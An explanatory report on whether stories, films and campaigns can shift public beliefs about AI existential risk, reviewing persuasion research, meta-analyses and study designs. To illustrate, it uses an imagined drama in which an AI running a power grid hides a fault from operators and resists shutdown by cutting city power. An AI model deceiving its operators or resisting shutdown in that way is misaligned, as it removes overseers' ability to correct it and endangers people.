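# Can storytelling campaigns change what the public believes about AI risk?

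## What is a storytelling campaign, and how can its effect be measured?

A storytelling campaign is an organised effort to change what people believe, support or do by making, funding or promoting stories. Governments and charities have run such campaigns for decades, often through radio and television serials about health. More recently, groups that worry about advanced artificial intelligence have started doing the same. They worry most about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. They hope that stories will make the public take this danger seriously and support policies against it. Researchers have studied the effects of stories about health and prejudice far more thoroughly than the effects of stories about AI.

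Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. By April 2026 he had shifted from covering the AI industry towards making narrative videos, some of which describe how superhuman AI could take over the world. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that he did so because "telling stories" about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion".

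Views of such videos are easy to count. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that sponsors YouTube creators, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.8 million for one sponsored episode of the science series SciShow. But a view means only that somebody played the video, so nobody can tell from it what the viewer thought afterwards or would have thought without watching it.

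### Stories made to persuade, and stories that persuade by accident

A narrative is an account with characters, a conflict and a resolution. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a review that pools 77 experimental comparisons from film, television and radio, uses a definition from health communication that also requires a beginning, a middle and an end. Arguments, statistics and bare warnings lack these parts. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, but it is a warning rather than a narrative because it has no characters or events.

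*The Entertainment-Education Strategy in Communication Campaigns* (Singhal and Rogers, 2001) gives four conditions for a campaign: somebody intends specific effects, in a relatively large number of people, within a set period, through an organised set of activities. Spartz's videos alone might fail the third condition. The funders behind much of this work come closer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, set out to engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media through its *AI Narrative Project* (2026), a $250,000 grant. *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, also belongs here because the Center for Humane Technology's page for the film offers viewers a discussion guide, a policy roadmap and a movement to join.

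Entertainment-education is popular entertainment designed to inform an audience or change its attitudes or behaviour. Singhal and Rogers list knowledge, attitudes and overt behaviour as its targets, and *The Status of Entertainment-Education* (Singhal and Rogers, 2004) adds social norms. It does not have to frighten its audience. For example, the Future of Life Institute gave $170,000 to Hollywood, Health & Society, a programme that supplies screenwriters with accurate information for their storylines (*University of Southern California*, 2023). The grant covered hopeful visions of a future with AI as well as the risks of nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI.

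Plenty of entertainment persuades people without being designed to. In 1969 Peruvian television broadcast *Simplemente María*, a soap opera about a migrant to the capital who takes evening literacy classes and becomes successful through her sewing. Singhal and Rogers report that sales of Singer sewing machines boomed and that more young girls enrolled in literacy and sewing classes. The Mexican producer Miguel Sabido noticed this and developed a method for producing such effects deliberately. Rahmani and colleagues divide their studies in the same way, into "education-first" and "entertainment-first" stories. Both kinds are evidence about what a campaign might achieve.

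Accidental persuasion is also a common subject of anecdotes. In *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. An aide who watched it with him said that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Other outlets soon ran headlines suggesting that the film had driven the order. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, replied that its role was modest at best. The original report also described months of meetings, and the fake images and cloned voices that Biden had seen and heard. Drezner seems right, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Biden hadn't watched the film, and other anecdotes of this kind have the same problem.

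### What a campaign may try to change

Whether a storytelling campaign worked depends on which of at least five outcomes it aimed to change: belief (how likely people think harm is), attitude (whether they regard AI favourably), salience (how important they think the issue is compared with others), support for a policy, or behaviour such as contacting a legislator. A campaign can change one of these without changing the others. For example, someone who watches a film in which an AI system escapes its makers might come to think harm is more likely but still not support any new policy.

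| Outcome | Question put to Ruth | Before the film | A week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years? | 5% | 20% |
| Attitude | Is AI good or bad for society? | Slightly good | Slightly good |
| Salience | Where does AI rank among these ten national problems? | Ninth | Ninth |
| Policy support | Should the law require safety tests for powerful AI? | Yes | Yes |
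| Behaviour | Have you contacted a legislator about AI? | No | No |

Ruth's estimate of the danger has quadrupled, but she won't contact her senator. She already supported testing, so her support could not rise. Suppose her brother Tom saw the same film. He still puts the risk at 20%, as he did before, but AI has moved from ninth to second on his list and he has called the senator's office. If a study measured only belief, it would show that the film affected Ruth but not Tom.

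Real surveys show something like Ruth's pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in the paper's own surveys, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Two of the four authors, Trippenbach and Scala, work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The paper aims to mobilise the public on AI and treats the low ranking as a main obstacle. It argues that when the public does not care much about an issue, elites and institutions settle the policy.

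The wording of a question can hide the gap between attitude and salience. When pollsters put the Center for AI Safety's sentence to American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents could agree without making any other problem a lower priority, so the result measures attitude more than salience.

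Rahmani and colleagues also treat salience, which they call "priorities", as separate from belief and attitude, and complain that researchers often neglect it or lump it in with other outcomes. Their main analysis compared stories with no message or an unrelated one, and only four of its 63 comparisons measured salience. They distinguish intentions, such as a viewer's plan to write to her representative, from behaviour, such as writing the letter.

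### Research designs and their typical errors

To measure a story's effect, researchers need to estimate what the same people would have thought without it. Study designs differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

In a randomised experiment with forced exposure, researchers randomly assign some participants to watch the story and others to watch nothing, or something unrelated. Since chance alone decides who sees what, the groups resemble each other on average, and a difference in their later answers that is too large to be luck comes from the story. This is strong evidence, but only that the story changed these answers among people who sat through it. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is known as a demand effect. A second problem is that many participants would never have chosen the story at home. An experiment can address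 this second problem by letting some participants pick what they watch and assigning the rest at random. Rahmani and colleagues recommend this design, and found no study in their collection that combined free choice with a comparison of stories and non-narrative messages.

Random assignment helps show a campaign's effect only when researchers compare the groups it created. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned Americans to read one of five packets about AI and analysed 815 of them. Four packets held neutral explainers. The fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, held article excerpts about catastrophic risks, which were more warnings and arguments than stories. Afterwards, its 97 readers had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But Hou and colleagues assessed this group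 by its change between two surveys, and did not compare it with the 718 people who read neutral explainers. The missing comparison matters most for the safety-testing result, because the two surveys asked different questions on that topic. If the second set prompted more negative answers, measured confidence would have fallen even if the articles had no effect. The finding about society is more reliable because both surveys asked the same question.

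In a field experiment, researchers test a story outside the laboratory. They might choose at random which villages receive a radio drama, then send interviewers some months later with a survey that has no obvious link to the programme. This reduces demand effects, and the result reflects how people really use media, including those who switch off after five minutes. However, some people in the chosen villages never listen, and some in the other villages hear the plot from someone they know, which makes the drama's effect harder to detect. Randomly assigning a dozen villages also leaves much more to chance than randomly assigning a thousand individuals, so Rahmani and colleagues excluded studies with too few randomly assigned groups. They found smaller average effects in field experiments than in laboratory or online experiments, although the stories and audiences also differed.

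A before-and-after survey without a control group is much weaker, because it can only compare the audience's answers with their own earlier ones. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Only about an hour separated the two surveys, so outside news is unlikely to explain the rise, as it could if they were weeks apart. Kestin and Soares name more likely sources of distortion. The audience chose to come, about half of them did not complete both surveys, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for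 high risk may feel some pressure to report a higher number.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers is easier still, but it can mistake existing differences between the groups for an effect of the campaign, as the Harvard figures show. After the talk, 96% of the matched attendees agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who were shown the same statement in 2023. The gap is 26 percentage points, but 93% of the attendees had already agreed before the talk, so self-selection and any changes since 2023 account for 23 of those points. Researchers can adjust for age, education or party, but rarely for the most important factor, how worried people were before they chose to attend.

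National poll trends avoid that problem because pollsters sample both viewers and non-viewers, but it is hard to separate a campaign's effect on them from the effects of other events at the time. *The AI Doc* opened on 27 March 2026. By 19 April, The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that industry-backed political groups were attacking AI safety advocates as "doomers". If poll results had changed that spring, any of these events could have contributed, and some could have shifted opinion in opposite directions.

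### Reading an effect size

Experiments use different scales, so reviewers convert their results into a common unit, the standardised effect size, written d. It is the difference between the treated and control groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread. Rahmani and colleagues use the standard deviation of each study's control group. If the control group averages 3.0 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.0, and viewers of a film average 3.2, d is 0.2.

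That number means little to a campaigner, who wants to know how many more people agree. Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested a conversion for use in medicine, and it works in the same way for opinion:

new share who agree = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

Here p is the share who agree without the story. The formula assumes that people's degrees of conviction follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that people answer "agree" once their conviction passes a fixed threshold. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which gives the share of the curve below any point. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts p into the distance between the average person's conviction and the threshold, in standard deviations. The formula then adds d, the amount by which the story raises everyone's conviction, and Φ converts the new distance back into the share who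 agree after the story.

Suppose 50% of people agree at the start. The average person is then exactly at the threshold, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. Adding 0.2 gives 0.2, and Φ(0.2) is 0.579, so agreement rises to about 58%, which is one extra person for every 13 who watch. The same shift raises agreement by less from other starting points, because fewer people are close to the threshold.

| Share who agree without the story | With d = 0.1 | With d = 0.2 | With d = 0.4 |
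|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 14.0% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 65.5% |
| 70% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| 90% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 95.4% |

The top row is most relevant to rare behaviour such as calling a legislator, where an effect of 0.2 adds about one caller per hundred viewers.

Furukawa and Leucht checked the method against ten drug trials with 4,278 schizophrenia patients, and 35 of its 36 estimates fell within the margin of error of the real results. Some of those margins were very wide, and the trials measured symptoms rather than opinions. The method also assumes that each group's scores form a single bell curve with the same spread, which is the assumption most likely to fail for a political subject. If the public has split into two camps with few people in between, an effect of 0.2 will move fewer people over the threshold than the table predicts.

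The table also applies only to people who see or hear the story. Suppose, generously, that each of the 1.8 million views of ControlAI's SciShow episode came from a different American adult, and that the episode had an effect of 0.2 on a question that split the country evenly. The viewers would be about 0.7% of roughly 260 million adults. Agreement would rise by eight points among them, but by only about 0.05 percentage points nationally. An ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, so it couldn't reliably detect that change.

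## How could a story change what people believe about a risk?

An experiment can show that a story changed people's answers without showing why. Campaigners need to know why, because the reason determines which parts of a story matter and whether a method that worked for vaccines should also work for AI. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and an imaginary example helps tell them apart.

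*Handover* is a six-part television drama. Lena runs the control room of a regional electricity grid and dismisses a colleague's worries about the AI system that now operates it. The system hides a fault from its operators. When engineers try to shut it down, it cuts power across the city, and Lena's father, who depends on a ventilator, dies. Lena asks the state legislature to require safety tests, and it does. Suppose that, in a properly randomised experiment, people who watch the drama then rate an AI catastrophe as more likely than people who don't. How did the drama change their beliefs?

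### Absorption

A story may change what people believe by absorbing them. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, called this absorption transportation, and defined it as a blend of attention, imagery and feeling focused on the story's events. They suggested three ways it could change beliefs. Absorbed people may lose sight of facts that contradict the story. Imagined events may come to feel like personal experience, which is a powerful source of attitudes. People also grow fond of the characters, whose opinions then carry more weight.

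Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 questions, such as whether the reader's mind wandered. In their first three experiments, students read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In two of the three, the more absorbed half of the students gave reliably higher estimates of how often stabbings happen. Students were about equally absorbed whether the story was labeled fact or fiction, which is encouraging for a drama like *Handover*.

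Those experiments compared people who happened to differ in absorption. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock varied absorption themselves. Students read about a boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice without food and refuse to harm each other. Some read as they would for pleasure, while others looked for words too hard for a fourth-grader. Looking for hard words lowered absorption from 63.8 to 59.0 on a scale from 15 to 105. It also lowered agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty, from 4.86 to 4.65 on a seven-point scale. Students who had read no story or an unrelated one averaged 4.50, so looking for hard words removed more than half of the story's effect.

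This is good evidence that how people read matters, but the word hunters also remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for recall, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when they adjusted for another measure of comprehension.

Raising absorption has proved harder than lowering it. Green and Appel (2024) report in *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the field, that telling readers to imagine themselves as a main character did not increase absorption, but showing people a favourable review of the story beforehand did. Researchers could test the absorption theory by showing such a review to half of *Handover*'s viewers before the first episode. If those viewers became more absorbed than the rest but no more worried about AI, that would be evidence against the theory.

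### Why absorption and agreement go together

Most of the other evidence is correlational. *Ethical Implications of Story Domain, Teller, and Receiver* (Van Laer, Feiereisen and Visconti, 2016) pooled 101 correlations from studies with 16,137 participants and found an average correlation of 0.32 between how absorbed people were in a story and how much it persuaded them. At that size, absorption statistically accounts for about a tenth of the variation in persuasion. The average was highest for advertisements and lower for stories about social causes (0.26) and health (0.19), which are closer to AI risk.

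A correlation like this can appear even when a story persuades nobody. Suppose 100 people watch *Handover*. Fifty already put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and find the drama gripping because it is about something they fear. The other fifty put it at 5% and are bored. The absorbed viewers are far more worried than the bored ones, although the drama changed nobody's estimate. Perceived realism could also produce the correlation, because a story that seems realistic may be both more gripping and more convincing. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (Green, 2004) found that the students most absorbed in a story about a gay man's fraternity reunion also tended to find it more realistic.

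Green and Brock tried to rule out the possibility that readers' existing beliefs affect how absorbed they become in a story. They asked 50 students for their beliefs weeks before the students read the mall story. Those beliefs did not predict absorption, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate link.

Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) show in *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* that the correlation can be misleading. They randomly assigned people in three samples to read either a story about two working parents in Denver who struggle to find childcare or a message that argued for the same policies without characters or plot.

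| Sample | Absorption, story compared with argument | Counter-arguing, story compared with argument | Correlation of absorption with policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,747 US adults | Lower | Higher | 0.42 |
| 297 state legislators | No clear difference | Higher | 0.34 |
| 500 users of a survey website | Higher | No clear difference | 0.28 |

The story reduced absorption among the US adults, yet a researcher who looked only at the last column would credit absorption with the story's effect in all three samples, and most of all in that one. The story still raised support more than the argument did among adults who had started out opposed to the policies, so it must have worked on them other than through absorption. Timing may explain part of the difference between samples, since Xu and colleagues surveyed the third one in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many childcare centres.

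Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, estimated how much of a story's effect passes through absorption, using the few randomised experiments that measured it. Straight after exposure, stories had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations over other messages, and only about 0.01 standard deviations of that ran through absorption. With so few studies, the true share could be larger, but the estimate gives little support to the idea that absorption is the main reason stories persuade.

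### Fewer objections

Someone who hears a lecturer warn that an AI system might resist its operators may think, "They'd just unplug it." The same person may not think of this while caught up in a story in which Lena is racing to the hospital. Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, proposed an explanation that extends the elaboration likelihood model, in which people either think an argument through or rely on shortcuts, such as the speaker's reputation. In their version, people engrossed in a plot and its characters have little attention or desire left for counter-arguing, so they accept claims they would otherwise dispute.

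Experiments support the first step. *Overcoming resistance through narratives* (Ratcliff and Sun, 2020) pooled nine experiments and found that stories provoked less resistance than non-narrative messages, by about 0.21 standard deviations. Resistance included counter-arguing, anger and a feeling of being pushed. Engagement and resistance were only weakly correlated (−0.13). The childcare story produced more counter-arguing than the plain message in two of its three samples.

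*Strategic Storytelling* (Krause and Rucker, 2020) found in three experiments that people process facts less carefully when they are part of a story. This makes weak facts more persuasive, but strong facts may persuade better on their own. If the case for AI risk is strong, a campaign could weaken it by putting it into a character's dialogue.

To test whether a story persuades people by reducing counter-arguing, researchers could ask *Handover*'s viewers to list their thoughts, and compare them with people who had read the same claims in an article. If viewers raised just as many objections and still changed their minds more, reduced counter-arguing could not explain the difference. The researchers would need to avoid counting thoughts such as "the company's boss is lying" as objections, because a viewer who thinks this disagrees with a character but agrees with the drama.

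### Learning from characters

The psychologist Albert Bandura's 1986 social cognitive theory concerns behaviour more than belief. When people see what happens to someone who acts, they become more likely to copy behaviour that brings rewards and avoid behaviour that brings harm. Watching someone similar succeed can also convince them that they could do the same. Identification, which means temporarily taking on a character's perspective and goals, should strengthen these effects.

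Green and Appel report that characters who start out resistant and then change are often the most effective. In one experiment, a woman's written account of the COVID-19 vaccine persuaded African American participants more when she began as a sceptic and changed her mind than when she favoured the vaccine throughout. Lena changes in a similar way, first dismissing her colleague and later campaigning for a law. But people can get vaccinated themselves, whereas most viewers of *Handover* can only ask somebody else to make AI safer.

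It also matters whom the audience identifies with. Green and Appel describe a study in which Israelis read a story about two characters who disagreed about campus demonstrations. Readers who identified with the character on the other side became more moderate, while those who identified with the one on their own side became more extreme. A viewer who works in the AI industry might well side with the company's boss.

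If viewers learn from Lena's example, they should contact their legislators more often after seeing her do so and succeed. To test this, a producer could film a second ending in which the legislature ignores her. If just as many viewers contacted their legislators after seeing that version, her success could not have been the reason.

### Vivid cases and single victims

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested this with recorded lists of names. One list had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of 99 people who heard lists like this, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

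Stories may make dangers easier to recall in the same way. According to Green and Appel, heavy television viewers tend to overestimate violence, and such patterns are stronger when people answer quickly than when researchers encourage them to think carefully. This would make sense if remembered scenes influenced quick judgements, although heavy viewers differ from other people in many ways. Choi, Chen and Guo's (2025) review of environmental messages, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, similarly found that stories raised people's perception of risk, especially on video.

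If this is how *Handover* works, viewers' worry about AI causing blackouts should rise more than their worry about AI helping someone design a virus, and whether they liked Lena should make little difference. An equal rise in both would suggest a different mechanism. Viewers may also remember the ending. Green and Appel report that people who watch crime fiction believe more strongly that the world is just, presumably because the detective usually catches the culprit. Lena's victory could similarly leave viewers thinking that somebody will deal with AI in time.

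The death of Lena's father draws on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to do more for one particular person than for many anonymous ones. The economist Thomas Schelling described it in 1968. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, gave people five dollars and a chance to donate to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened Rokia's appeal. Later work suggests the effect is usually much smaller. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, pooled the research and found an average correlation of 0.05.

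These experiments measured willingness to help, so the father's death should increase support for safety laws without changing how likely viewers think a catastrophe is. If a version in which the blackout kills 200 unnamed patients raised support just as much, focusing on a single victim would have no added effect.

### Who chooses to watch

These mechanisms only work if people watch or read the story. A story could have a large effect simply because people who avoid lectures about AI will watch a thriller. Lectures tend to attract people who already agree, as the Harvard talk on AI extinction did. If *Handover* persuaded each viewer no better than a lecture but drew a hundred times as many people, it would change about a hundred times as many minds, or more if its viewers were less convinced beforehand.

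Rahmani and colleagues suggest that attracting an audience may be the main advantage of stories, because they found no reliable difference between narrative and other messages once people were watching or listening. But participants in those comparisons did not choose what they watched or heard, so the results cannot show whether stories attract larger or different audiences.

Direct tests are scarce. Green and Appel describe one in which people spent longer reading weight-loss messages about individual cases than messages with general statistics, and the individual cases also changed behaviour more. This doesn't show that people who avoid the subject of AI will watch six hours of drama about it. A streaming service could test that by asking subscribers how worried they are about AI, then offering them *Handover*, a lecture on the same subject and some unrelated programmes. The argument from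 reach would fail if the drama drew no more people than the lecture, or if most of the people it drew were already worried.

### A danger with no past victims

Nobody has yet died in an AI takeover, and extinction would leave no one to learn from it. People can remember real floods and car crashes, so a story about one adds to the cases they know, but every AI takeover they can remember is fictional. A vivid drama might therefore have unusual influence, because viewers have no real cases to compare it with, or they might dismiss it as science fiction. Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fiction made little difference to its influence. This supports the first possibility, but only weakly, because their story was about a stabbing, and everyone already knows that stabbings happen.

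Audiences also seem selective about what they take from fiction. According to Green and Appel, readers adopt general claims more readily than details specific to the story's world. Viewers of *Handover* might come to believe that AI systems can deceive their operators without believing that an AI system runs their local grid.

A story about takeover can be plausible without resembling anything in viewers' lives. Green and Appel think plausibility matters more than resemblance for absorption, since people often become absorbed in stories set on other planets. But in a study of advertisements and public service messages, it was resemblance to everyday life that predicted how strongly people identified with characters. Stories also persuade partly by reminding people of their own experiences. Someone whose chatbot has invented a source may remember that when the system lies to Lena, but has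 no similar experience to recall when it takes over a city.

The identifiable victim effect seems the poorest fit for extinction risk. Donors believed they could help Rokia, a single child, but the victims of extinction would be everyone, including people not yet born. A story about one victim might make viewers care more about the harm it shows, such as a blackout, without making them more concerned about extinction.

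People can learn from a character who acts against a danger and gets results, even if the danger has had no past victims, so this may be the most promising way to change behaviour. Absorption and reduced counter-arguing don't require past victims either, but they can spread false beliefs as well as true ones. Green and Brock cite an experiment in which readers of fiction picked up the idea that mental illness is contagious. Most people could check that claim against what they know of real patients, but they can't check *Handover* against a real takeover because none has happened.

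## How large are the effects of stories in experiments, and do they last?

Rahmani and colleagues carried out the largest review so far of how much stories on film, television and radio persuade people. They pooled 377 findings from 77 randomised comparisons, with 24,380 participants in 12 countries, and found that stories moved their audiences by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. That average covers very different audiences, from students who watched a clip in a laboratory and filled in a questionnaire straight away to Rwandans who listened to a radio drama for a year. Anyone planning a campaign about AI risk needs to know which of these audiences theirs will resemble.

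### How the review worked

Rahmani and colleagues searched six academic databases for work from 2009 to 2020, combining terms such as "edutainment" and "narrative persuasion" with terms such as "randomized" and "trial". They found 8,920 articles. They kept only randomised experiments on film, television, radio or podcasts, so the review leaves out written stories. Each experiment also needed a comparison group that received no message, an unrelated message, or the same information without a story. After these and other cuts, 57 articles remained. The search may have missed experiments that tested a film but were described in other terms, such as "media effects".

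The combined analysis gave more weight to precise findings. A finding with half the standard error of another counted four times as much. The analysis also used a model that accounts for the similarity of answers from the same people. Without it, an experiment with ten questions about vaccines would have had far more influence than an equally good one with a single question.

One of their rules may make the average slightly too high. When it was unclear which way a story should push its audience, they recorded the size of the effect but not its direction. Suppose a thriller has no real effect, and chance produces −0.1 in one experiment and +0.1 in another. The average should be zero, but this rule would make it 0.1. Selective publication seems a smaller worry. The small experiments in the collection don't show larger effects than the big ones, as they would if journals had accepted small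 experiments only when the effects were large.

### The average effect

In 63 of the 77 comparisons, researchers tested a story against no message or an unrelated one. The table gives the average effect for each kind of outcome. The 95% interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the stories may have had no effect on that outcome. The last column is for an audience that starts out evenly split.

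| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval | New share, from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.236 | 0.139 to 0.332 | 59% |
| Attitudes | 0.276 | 0.149 to 0.404 | 61% |
| Beliefs | 0.316 | 0.082 to 0.550 | 62% |
| Intentions | 0.299 | 0.114 to 0.484 | 62% |
| Behaviour | 0.210 | 0.008 to 0.411 | 58% |
| Priorities | 0.163 | −0.129 to 0.455 | 56% |
| Social norms | 0.058 | −0.185 to 0.301 | 52% |

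A gain of nine percentage points is large for one evening of entertainment. The estimate for beliefs is the highest but imprecise, and the interval for behaviour only just excludes zero. Rahmani and colleagues add that few stories broadly changed people's values. Attitudes changed on the specific issues a story raised, so a film about an AI system that escapes its makers may do little to change opinions on broader issues, such as regulating technology companies.

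The evidence on whether stories change people's priorities is inconclusive, which is frustrating for advocates who think the main obstacle is AI's low rank among public concerns. The four studies that measured priorities gave estimates from 0.035 to 0.686. With so few studies, the review could reliably have detected only an average effect of about 0.37 or more. Experiments with television news in the early 1980s give some reason for hope, since they found that coverage had more effect on which problems people thought about than on their opinions of those problems. But nobody has shown that a drama does the same.

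Stories made to educate people had almost the same average effect (0.233) as ordinary entertainment (0.241). But researchers usually tested the educational stories in the field and the entertainment in laboratories, where effects tend to be larger. Under the same conditions, the educational stories might have had a larger effect. The similar averages therefore don't show that a campaign could do as well by promoting an existing thriller as by paying for a new story.

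### Laboratory and field

Effects averaged 0.322 in laboratory experiments (interval 0.188 to 0.455), 0.276 in online experiments (−0.018 to 0.570) and only 0.112 in field experiments (−0.080 to 0.303). If 100,000 evenly divided people saw a film, about 9,300 more would agree based on the overall average, and about 4,500 more based on the field average. The field interval ranges from a fall to 47% agreement to a rise to 62%, so the average field effect could be zero even though some individual programmes clearly worked.

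Part of the gap may come from people who never saw the story. In one Tanzanian experiment in the Rahmani and colleagues collection, researchers encouraged some secondary-school students to watch a television series about entrepreneurs and others to watch a film that aired at the same time, but students could ignore the encouragement. If a series has an effect of 0.2 on those who watch it but only half of the group encouraged to watch it does so, a comparison of the whole groups will show about 0.1. A campaign that multiplies the field average by its number of confirmed viewers may therefore underestimate its effect, because non-viewers have already lowered that average.

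On the other hand, some of the "field" experiments gave people little choice. In one, 375 students watched either a prime-time television clip of a woman breastfeeding in public or an unrelated clip. That is much closer to a laboratory experiment than to watching television at home, where people choose what to watch, so the effect of ordinary viewing could be smaller still.

Differences between the stories and audiences could also explain some of the gap. But Rahmani and colleagues cite research in which the same story had a stronger effect in laboratory-like settings than in the field, which suggests that the setting matters too.

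*Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) instead found larger effects in the field (about 0.23 standard deviations) than in the laboratory (about 0.10). But only six of its 34 comparisons came from the field. Most of those six used stories tailored to their audience, such as videos for women from a particular ethnic group, and most used video, which worked better than print in the review as a whole. The comparison groups also received a message, but without a story, so the figures measure the advantage of stories over other messages. The estimates from Rahmani and colleagues are more relevant for judging what a campaign film does compared with no film.

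### How long the effects last

Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.268 when researchers measured it straight after the story (interval 0.168 to 0.368) and 0.199 when they waited, usually between a week and two years (interval 0.033 to 0.364). The difference is not statistically significant, and at first sight the effects seem to barely fade.

But these averages come largely from different experiments. Researchers rarely contact students six months after showing them a four-minute clip, but they have good reason to follow up with the audience of a serial that ran for a year. Suppose a serial had an effect of 0.4 at the end of its run and 0.2 six months later, while a clip had an effect of 0.25 that nobody measured again. A reviewer who compared the clip's immediate effect with the serial's delayed effect would see a drop from 0.25 to 0.2 and miss that the serial had lost half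 its effect.

Studies that question the same people more than once avoid this problem, so they are better evidence than the two averages. In almost all of those Rahmani and colleagues describe, the effect declined, though it sometimes remained visible after more than a year. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions*, Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues (2025) pooled 39 controlled studies on health and found a similar drop, from 0.32 at the end of the programme to 0.23 at follow-up. Only 17 of the studies contributed to the follow-up figure, so some of the drop could again reflect a change in the mix of studies.

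The review by Oschatz and Marker compares stories with other messages, so it doesn't show whether the effects of stories last. Each of its 14 studies measured participants right after a single message and again about two months later, on average. The advantage of stories was 0.14 at first and 0.16 later, but this gap could stay stable even if both effects faded. For example, if a story's effect fell from 0.40 to 0.24 and an argument's fell from 0.26 to 0.10, the story would still be ahead by 0.14. Oschatz and Marker think something like this happens, because people see so many other messages in the meantime.

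The advantage may shrink over time, though the evidence is weak because it comes from comparing different studies. In Oschatz and Marker's data, studies with longer delays found smaller advantages, by about 0.002 for each extra day. They call this close to zero, but over two months it adds up to about 0.12, which is most of the advantage.

The effect of a single film will therefore probably shrink over the following months, but nobody can say confidently how fast. More than half of the studies in the Rahmani collection measured the effect only once, immediately after the story. Repeating the message might help, but Shen and colleagues found no study in their collection that tested more than one exposure, and they warn that repetition could backfire.

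### Stories compared with arguments and statistics

The effects above mostly compare a story with no message. An organisation that has already decided to communicate must choose, for example, between paying for a drama and paying for a plain explainer with the same information. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons of this kind. On average, the story's effect was larger by 0.231, with an interval from −0.133 to 0.595.

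The estimated advantage of stories over explainers, 0.231, is hard to take at face value. Stories had an effect of 0.236 compared with nothing, so if the estimate were right, explainers would have almost no effect. It is more likely that a few unusual results raised the estimate. The advantage for attitudes was 0.444, but its interval, from −0.541 to 1.429, is too wide to be useful. For the other outcomes, the advantage ranged from 0.008 (beliefs) to 0.142 (behaviour), and none of these figures was statistically distinguishable from zero.

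Two other reviews, which also include written stories, point to a small advantage for stories. Shen and colleagues found an advantage of about 0.12 across 25 health studies with 9,330 participants, and Oschatz and Marker found 0.14. If a plain message brought agreement to 55%, a story with that advantage would bring it to about 60%. In Shen and colleagues' review, written stories did worse than audio and video ones, especially when they were shorter than 400 words.

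A campaigner cannot count on a story persuading people better than a plain message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the data from Shen and colleagues to estimate what a new study might find. The range of likely results, called a prediction interval, runs from an advantage of about 0.2 for the plain message to one of nearly 0.5 for the story. On those figures, the plain message would do better in roughly one case in five. The paper examined 30 such choices, including humour, strong or weak threats and the use of pictures, and found that most made little difference on average and that either option could turn out more persuasive.

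Stories' advantage in persuasion is smaller than the drop in resistance that Ratcliff and Sun found, perhaps because people can stop objecting to a message without agreeing with it. A viewer who enjoys a thriller about AI and raises no objections may not have thought about whether its events could happen.

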